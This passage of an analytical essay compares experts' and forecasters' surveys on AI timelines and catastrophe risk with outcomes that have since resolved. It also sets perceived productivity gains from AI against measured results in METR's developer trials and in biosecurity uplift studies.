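| If the main cause is | Future specialists at the start | After the course | Future specialists' answers on unrelated dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | No more worried than others | Estimates move towards the specialists' | Like other people's |
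| Selection by prior belief | Already more worried about AI | Little change | Like other people's |
| Lasting temperament | Already more worried about AI | Little change | Higher than other people's |

The existing studies cover only parts of this design. The XPT asked people about unrelated dangers, but only after they had become experts. Field assigned information at random, but only a few minutes of it. The Harvard event offered more information, but only to people who had chosen to come.

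The full study would be slow and expensive because few students go on to work on AI risk. AI safety training programmes with more suitable applicants than places could run a cheaper version by choosing among those applicants at random. The accepted and rejected applicants would then have the same interests and temperaments on average, so a later difference in their estimates would come from the programme. That difference might still come from the new colleagues rather than the arguments, given how much participants in the adversarial collaboration relied on their peers. To check, the organisers could give a random group of rejected applicants the same reading to do alone.

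## Repeated surveys and forecasts that have resolved

Two groups of experts can disagree for years while both pay attention to events. If their answers contain information about AI, they should change when AI changes, and forecasts that have resolved should be more accurate than a simple guess. Researchers can now check both, because ESPAI has surveyed AI researchers with nearly the same questions in several different years, and the outcomes of some forecasts from other surveys are known.

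### Dates that moved

Grace and colleagues compare the first three rounds of ESPAI:

| Combined forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. Because the combined forecast stayed near 2060 until 2022, the expected wait shrank by about as much time as had passed, which is reasonable if AI had progressed at roughly the expected speed. A respondent who ignored those six years of progress and always said "45 years from now" would have answered 2061 in 2016 and 2067 in 2022.

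FAOL is harder to explain, because its date moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and then 48 years earlier in 2023, for a net change of only 22 years earlier. No obvious development had made full automation so much more distant by 2022. Much of the movement may be noise, since only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and the curve that far ahead is largely extrapolation.

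The shift to an earlier HLMI date after 2022 is too large to be chance. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, the average time until an even chance of HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval about 8 to 17). The answers about fixed dates are harder to compare because, as Adamczewski points out, "20 years from now" means a different calendar year in each survey.

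OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. Both were big news, and both were also real evidence of what AI could do with language. A shared mood would have moved all the dates, whereas the evidence should have moved those for language tasks most. These are some of the changes among respondents who received fixed probabilities:

| Milestone | Fall in years to an even chance, 2022 to 2023 |
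|---|---|
| Automate the job of AI researcher | 21.8 |
| HLMI | 12.5 |
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 6.1 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 2.7 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 |
| Automate the job of truck driver | −0.1 |
| Prove publishable mathematical theorems | −0.1 |
| Assemble LEGO from instructions | −0.4 |

A respondent who kept to the same calendar date would report a wait just over one year shorter. The dates for writing and speech moved earlier by more than that, while those for laundry, trucks and LEGO hardly moved or moved slightly later. Each estimate is rough (the interval for laundry runs from −3.4 to 4.7 years), and there is at least one exception, a robot that outruns humans over five kilometres, for which the wait fell by 3.5 years. Still, respondents noticing what had improved would explain the pattern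 much better than a general shift in mood would.

The HLMI date moved further than this evidence seems to justify. HLMI includes folding laundry and proving theorems, and respondents did not expect either much sooner than before. They may have reasoned that automated AI researchers would quickly solve the remaining problems, which would fit the much earlier date they gave for automating that job. Or "high-level machine intelligence" may have sounded closer in 2023. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but a general impression of AI probably influences answers to a broad question like HLMI more than answers to a specific one about LEGO.

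### A median that stayed at 5%

The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A median tends to stay at a round number even when many answers change, so the constant 5% doesn't show that seven years of events made no difference to respondents. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave 10% or more, and a few more such answers would have raised the median to 10%. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, and the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%.

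This fall doesn't show that researchers became less worried. Both surveys included the same two questions asking directly about extinction, and Grace and colleagues report that the mean answer to each changed by at most about one point. Fewer than 170 people answered each question in 2022, so each mean for that year is uncertain by about two points, but a general fall of five points should have been visible.

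Part of the fall on the headline question could come from people who quit the survey. In 2022, 76% of participants answered this question, compared with 97% in 2023. If those who didn't answer in 2022 were less worried than the rest, that year's mean was too high. But even if all of them had answered 0%, the mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean of 9%. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, so a framing effect may explain some of the remaining fall.

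Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which fell between ESPAI rounds and gave a different median. Its 524 respondents, who had published at two of the same conferences, gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

It is unclear whether the risk answers should have changed after 2022. The headline question assumes HLMI will exist, so news that it may come sooner doesn't directly affect the answer. An earlier arrival would leave less time to make the technology safe, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But in 2023 governments began to discuss regulation and many scientists signed public warnings, which are reasons to lower it. An unchanged estimate could therefore come from a respondent who weighed all this carefully or from one who never thought about it.

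Answers to other questions that assume HLMI were just as stable. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Different people took part each time, so these figures may reflect a settled view in the field about what would follow HLMI, or they may equally be the numbers people tend to write when they have no clear view.

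A question with a deadline would be a better test. The 2023 ESPAI added a question about extinction within the next 100 years. If respondents come to expect HLMI much sooner, more of the danger falls within that period, so their estimates should rise unless they also come to think AI is safer.

The 2024 round could extend these comparisons. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The journal paper published that October reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016.

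### The same people nine months later

ESPAI invites new authors each time, so its averages can change because different people answer. LEAP avoids this problem by returning to the same panel. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026:

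| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% (about 40 people) raised their answers by more than one level and 11% (about 29) lowered theirs by more than one. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

The group averages are more informative. The superforecasters, who had expected less from AI than the experts, raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, closing half of the gap. We would expect this if people correct their forecasts in response to events and those who were furthest off have the most to correct. The public's forecasts barely changed, perhaps because most people follow AI less closely.

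Another question in the same wave concerned METR's measure of how long a software task can be, in hours of expert work, before AI models fall below an 80% success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

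The same panellists also forecast whether most of the panel would one day agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50% chance by 2050, which implies a 40% chance overall by 2050. ESPAI's respondents had given HLMI, which also includes physical work, a 50% chance by 2047. The two surveys asked different questions of different experts, so the comparison doesn't show that experts' timelines lengthened.

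LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| By | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts connect risk with the pace of progress, and their risk estimates for the whole century differ by a factor of five depending on that pace. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. ESPAI's risk answers showed no such connection when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the connection was much easier to see in LEAP's question because the description of the pace and the request for a risk estimate were in the same sentence.

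In the XPT four years earlier, the AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12%, higher than LEAP's experts did even assuming rapid progress. This is weak evidence of how opinion has changed, because the XPT's experts were different people and many of them had ties to effective altruism. Repeating the LEAP question with the same panel would give much better evidence.

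High estimates of AI's danger go together with high expectations of its benefits. The tenth wave covered benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panellists associated rapid progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

### Thirty-eight questions with known answers

Answers that change with events may still be wrong, so the next test is accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 forecasts with what happened.

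Superforecasters and experts on questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3% of participants. The participants' forecasts therefore contained information about the world that most people's did not.

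However, the typical participant did no better than two rules that need no expertise. One was to assume that nothing would change, and the other was to extend the current trend. Many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This supports combining many answers, as ESPAI does, but also suggests comparing the result with a trend line.

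On AI, both groups expected too little. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
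| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly closer than the superforecasters, but it is hard to say by how much. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 on the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', favouring the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same advance in language models. If they were a single surprise, the ratio would be only about 2.5 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these two figures.

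The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they shared specialists' usual optimism about their own technology. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

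The institute compared participants' accuracy on these short-run questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold a distinctive view of those risks, so accuracy did not help to decide who was right about extinction.

Skill and risk estimates could still be weakly related. Someone's score on 38 questions, several of which depend on the same events, is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and the reliability is 0.3 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the risk estimates. By Spearman's formula, the observed correlation would be about 0.15, which could easily go undetected in a tournament with 169 participants, though a strong relationship is less likely to have gone undetected.

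The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

XPT participants made their forecasts when few people had used a chatbot, and they had to look about three years ahead. AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, ran a survey with a shorter horizon, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

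Most of the forecasters had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, so they were much more worried than ESPAI's respondents. If worry had made them exaggerate progress in general, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
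|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
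| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and somewhat too high on one. New results from OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting figures while the survey was open, which made the forecasting a little easier. The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, although an outdated starting figure may explain some of this. Their only clear overestimate was of how much the public would worry.

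The forecasters did less well at predicting whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score measures the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The three forecasts score (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

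Three questions are too few to support a conclusion. They also concern OpenAI's decisions rather than the danger itself, and some respondents explicitly considered whether the company would want to report higher risks.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. In the XPT, too, people with different long-run views had similar short-run accuracy. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

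### Scoring ESPAI's own milestones

In 2023, ESPAI asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

AI did it within three years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

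ESPAI's wording requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". The Riemann proof may not qualify, because Alpöge guided the approach. The Navier–Stokes proof fits better, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem, a looser condition that the Riemann proof clearly meets.

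ESPAI's forecast of an even chance by 2050 allowed for the 2026 proofs but made them a considerable surprise. If the chance were the same every year, an event with a 50% chance within 27 years would have about a 7% chance within three.

Other forecasters were surprised too, though less so. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% with 230 forecasters, apparently in late 2025. A stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024), had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. It required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Unlike ESPAI's respondents, these forecasters could take the progress since 2023 into account.

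It would be unfair to judge ESPAI by its most spectacular miss. The next table adds three tasks from the 2016 round, with dates from the paper on that round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and another from 2023:

| Task | Asked in | Even chance by | AI could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | about 2022 | later than forecast |
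| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2016 | about 2024 | by 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | about 2026 | by 2023 |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | by 2026 |

The forecast for laundry was too early, because no robot could match a shop employee in 2022. The forecasts for programming and essays were a few years too late. The forecast for building a payment website was reasonably accurate, since AI agents now do this kind of programming.

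The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks is a better test than the dates they gave. In 2016, they expected the laundry robot first, then the Python programs, then the essay. AI wrote the programs and the essay before it could fold the laundry. In 2023, they expected AI to wire a new house by 2040 and put the mathematics problem last, ten years after the wiring. Mathematics has overtaken wiring as well. In both rounds, respondents seem to have underestimated how much easier it is for AI to work with text and symbols than with physical objects. Five tasks are too few to judge the whole order, so someone should score all 39.

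Scoring all of the forecasts will be hard. ESPAI counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 round pointed out that events can therefore show that a forecast date was too late, but never that it was too early. If no robot folds laundry quickly in 2030, a defender of the forecast can say that no lab tried hard enough. A list of clear misses will therefore contain mostly forecasts that were too late, even if respondents were just as often too early.

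Later rounds offer some evidence that earlier forecasts gave dates that were too early. Grace and colleagues compared the dates for 18 tasks in the new surveys with those from 2016, and 15 were later. But the curves that turn answers into dates start on the day of the survey, so even a task that AI can already do gets a date in the future. Some of the 15 dates may have moved later only for this reason.

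### From milestones to extinction

The surprises in mathematics and on standard tests all point towards faster progress than most forecasters expected. It is tempting to conclude that their estimates of extinction were also too low. How much follows depends on how the two are connected:

chance of disaster by a date = chance of HLMI by that date × chance of disaster if HLMI comes

ESPAI's combined forecast gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2110, and the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Multiplying the two gives 4%. This ignores disasters caused by weaker AI and the delay between HLMI and a disaster. Someone who now feels certain that HLMI will come by 2110 should raise the 4% to 5%. Even a large mistake about the pace of AI changes the result by only one percentage point, as long as the 5% estimate for an extremely bad outcome stays the same.

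The second factor, the chance of a catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, may change, since LEAP's experts thought rapid progress made a catastrophe five times as likely. The first factor, the chance that advanced AI arrives, matters more for people who doubted it would come this century. The XPT's superforecasters' median for extinction rose more than fourfold when they had to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, so they have more reason to revise their estimates after the proofs of 2026 than ESPAI's typical respondent, who already expected HLMI within a few decades.

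Test scores and theorems give almost no information about the second factor, which depends largely on how people and governments handle very capable systems. In the XPT and AI Digest results, people with very different long-run expectations predicted the next few years about equally well, which is consistent with this.

Forecasts about harm and government action test skills closer to the ones that matter. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but forecasters who expected governments to step in early were more nearly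 right than a strict score will show.

The same wave asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031, and the superforecasters' answers imply about 18%. These forecasts are so close that the outcome will do little to show which group forecasts better. To compare forecasters this way, the institute would need dozens of questions on which people who fear extinction and people who don't give clearly different answers.

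## Experts' perceptions of present AI checked against measurement

Researchers can check people's beliefs about present AI now, by asking how much it helps people or what it can already do and then measuring the same thing. Tosi, Aldag and Storey made this kind of comparison between managers' perceptions and company accounts. Few studies of AI have done both with the same people. The best known is a trial by the AI evaluator METR, in which programmers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their own work.

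### Developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the average task took two hours.

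METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. They received a detailed description of the trial and earned more if their prediction was close.

| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Forecast of 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast of 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
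| Measured effect | +19% |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed these developers only slightly. But the 20% saving they perceived is far outside that interval, so they were wrong about AI's effect even if the slowdown was partly due to chance.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also reported the actual times themselves (other measures of time gave similar results), and these added up to a slowdown even though their overall impression was of a speed-up.

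The outside experts may have relied on earlier research. Two earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, and the experts' estimates of 38% and 39% are about halfway between those results. If so, their error in the four-part model would be a mistake in W that the whole group shared.

The developers' optimism may have caused some of the slowdown. They were free to work without AI, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues name other likely causes, including the size of the projects, the developers' deep knowledge of them, and the unreliability of the AI, since developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. They warn against applying the result to programmers in general.

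People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. The measured gain of 56% comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), a trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), participants estimated their own gain at about 35%.

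The participants' estimates in the two trials differ by 15 percentage points, but the measured effects differ by 75. People may have based their estimates partly on a general belief that AI cuts working time by a quarter or a third, whatever its effect on their own task. Two trials with different tools and different kinds of programmer are weak evidence for this, but it would explain why one group's estimate was too high and the other's too low.

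### When developers refused to work without AI

The 19% slowdown describes AI tools from early 2025 and is no guide to the effect of current ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Effect of allowing AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
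| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR regards them as an unreliable signal that probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

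This is non-response bias, and it fairly clearly makes the trial understate the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on tasks that developers submit and 60% on tasks they hold back, which make up a fifth of their work. The trial would show a saving of 5%, while the true figure would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60, or 16%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) describes a similar calculation with METR's data. It raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%, under assumptions that the analyst chose to favour a high figure.

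Developers' belief that AI helps them gets harder to test as it gets stronger, because those who believe it most firmly won't give up AI for the test. METR's other ideas include shorter trials with higher pay and experiments with fixed tasks.

Other evidence suggests that the benefit has grown since. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had AI models estimate how long each piece of their finished work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

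### Where perception and measurement agree

The clearest agreement between perception and measurement comes from an experiment on coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely on their own. According to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used an agent understood the resulting code less well than people who used a chatbot, and they generally rated their own understanding lower. Participants who thought they understood their code better also scored better on questions about it and on a task that required them to extend it. They were judging their own understanding, to which they had direct access, and the correlation doesn't show that they judged correctly how much they understood.

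Developers' reports of higher productivity also agree with activity logs, at least in direction. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had made them slightly or much more productive. In the logs, the number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. But developers can type more without achieving more, and nobody assigned the tools at random, so the AI users may have differed from the non-users from the start.

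The comparison is less direct for the size of the gain. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work was with AI, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Both answers can be honest. A researcher's essential work might take 40 hours a week without AI and 30 with it. If the researcher spends the 10 saved hours on charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours without AI, the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much as 10 hours of essential work done without AI, the value of the week's output has risen by a quarter. Someone who asks only about speed will therefore get a much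 larger number than someone who asks about value.

Kwa (2026), in a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, tried to work out the gain at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The simplest version of the calculation is:

gain in a researcher's output = (growth in code)^(share of time spent on coding before AI)

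With a share of one half, this gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8. After allowing for differences between important and trivial code, Kwa estimates about 2.5 times, somewhat higher than METR's respondents' median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work.

Even this rough agreement supports the self-reports less than it seems to. Kwa chose a share of one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, so the objective measure depends partly on opinion. A share of 30% would give a gain of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, Kwa's more cautious model gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. The two figures also describe different people. Anthropic's own staff reported a median gain of 4 times in March 2026, well above Kwa's estimate.

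Studies that track finished work in companies have found smaller effects. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites increases in completed code changes of between a few per cent and just over 60%, though mostly for older kinds of tool. Many developers seem to be right that AI now helps them, but it is still unclear how much they overestimate the gain.

### A threshold that AI had already passed

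Unlike developers, who judge AI from daily use, experts on its dangers often have to judge abilities they have never tried. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk that people, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The respondents also estimated when AI would reach certain levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

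*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, then gave virologists the test and compared their results with those of AI models. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025. Models have improved since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a score of 52% on the same test, against 21.1% for human experts, and Beam only tied for third among 13 models.

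The median expert had put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI reached this level by early 2026. Someone who gives both answers consistently must think it at most 20% likely that AI would do so, and should raise the estimate fivefold on learning the test result. (With safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, the median fell back to 0.4% even in a scenario where AI gave many non-experts dangerous abilities.)

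But the 1.5% is experts' prediction of what they would think if AI passed the test, made before they knew that it had. Someone who learns that AI passed years early may also decide that the test means less than they had assumed. After the o3 result, the institute asked 77 other forecasters about a similar but slightly broader event in 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. Either many of them hadn't heard of the result, or they doubted that a good score makes an epidemic much more likely.

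A later trial gave them a reason for doubt. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. All of them had access to the internet, and a random half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many beginners would complete all three main tasks:

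| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successful beginners without AI and four with it. The forecasters' 27% would have meant about twenty successes with AI, so their forecast was clearly too high. A small benefit remains possible, because if the true success rate with AI were 10%, four or fewer of the 77 people using it would succeed about one time in ten.

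The virologists' largest mistake was overestimating beginners, 30% of whom they expected to succeed without AI. They thought AI would raise this rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double it. People who have done such work for years may forget how hard it is to learn. The group with the most knowledge of the subject was the least accurate, although 17 virologists are too few to say much about virologists in general.

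Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, which could be due to the trial results or to the forecasters having seen each other's estimates.

In these two studies, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test, as participants in the XPT did, and overestimated how much it would help people do practical work. A general tendency to guess too high or too low can't explain both errors. A more likely explanation is that test scores are a weaker guide to practical usefulness than experts assume, at least for the models of 2025.

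### Why people misjudge present AI

The developers in METR's first trial may have judged time by how hard the work felt. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort". *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,237 American adults. Some predicted how long 24 short tasks would take, and others did the tasks, with or without AI. Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. People expected AI to save 69 seconds and help from a highly intelligent person to save 17. AI saved some time on the harder tasks but not overall, though it made the work feel easier.

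In a related experiment, experience didn't correct the error. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people correctly predicted how much effort tasks would take with AI, but expected them to take 43 seconds when they took 86. Those who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined to use it again and to believe it was faster. The participants were ordinary adults doing tasks of a minute or two, so the results make the explanation plausible for professional programmers but don't prove it.

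This mechanism can only affect estimates of long-run risk indirectly, because nobody can judge the chance of extinction by how tiring a task feels. A researcher who overestimates how much AI speeds up their own research may expect AI to take over research sooner, and so give an earlier date for HLMI. But that mistake gives them no information about whether HLMI would end badly.

Out-of-date knowledge is a more general problem. Within months, the biology experts' forecasts proved to be off by years, and their profession gave them no particular reason to try each new model. Evidence about people's mistakes also goes out of date. In METR's 2026 survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowing about the earlier trial and correcting for it, but acknowledges that they may have relied on it too much.

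Outdated knowledge can make forecasts of when AI will be able to do something much worse. It matters less for a question like ESPAI's, which assumes that HLMI exists and asks about the long run. The main danger for that question is outdated knowledge about what makes AI systems safe or unsafe, which most respondents don't work on.

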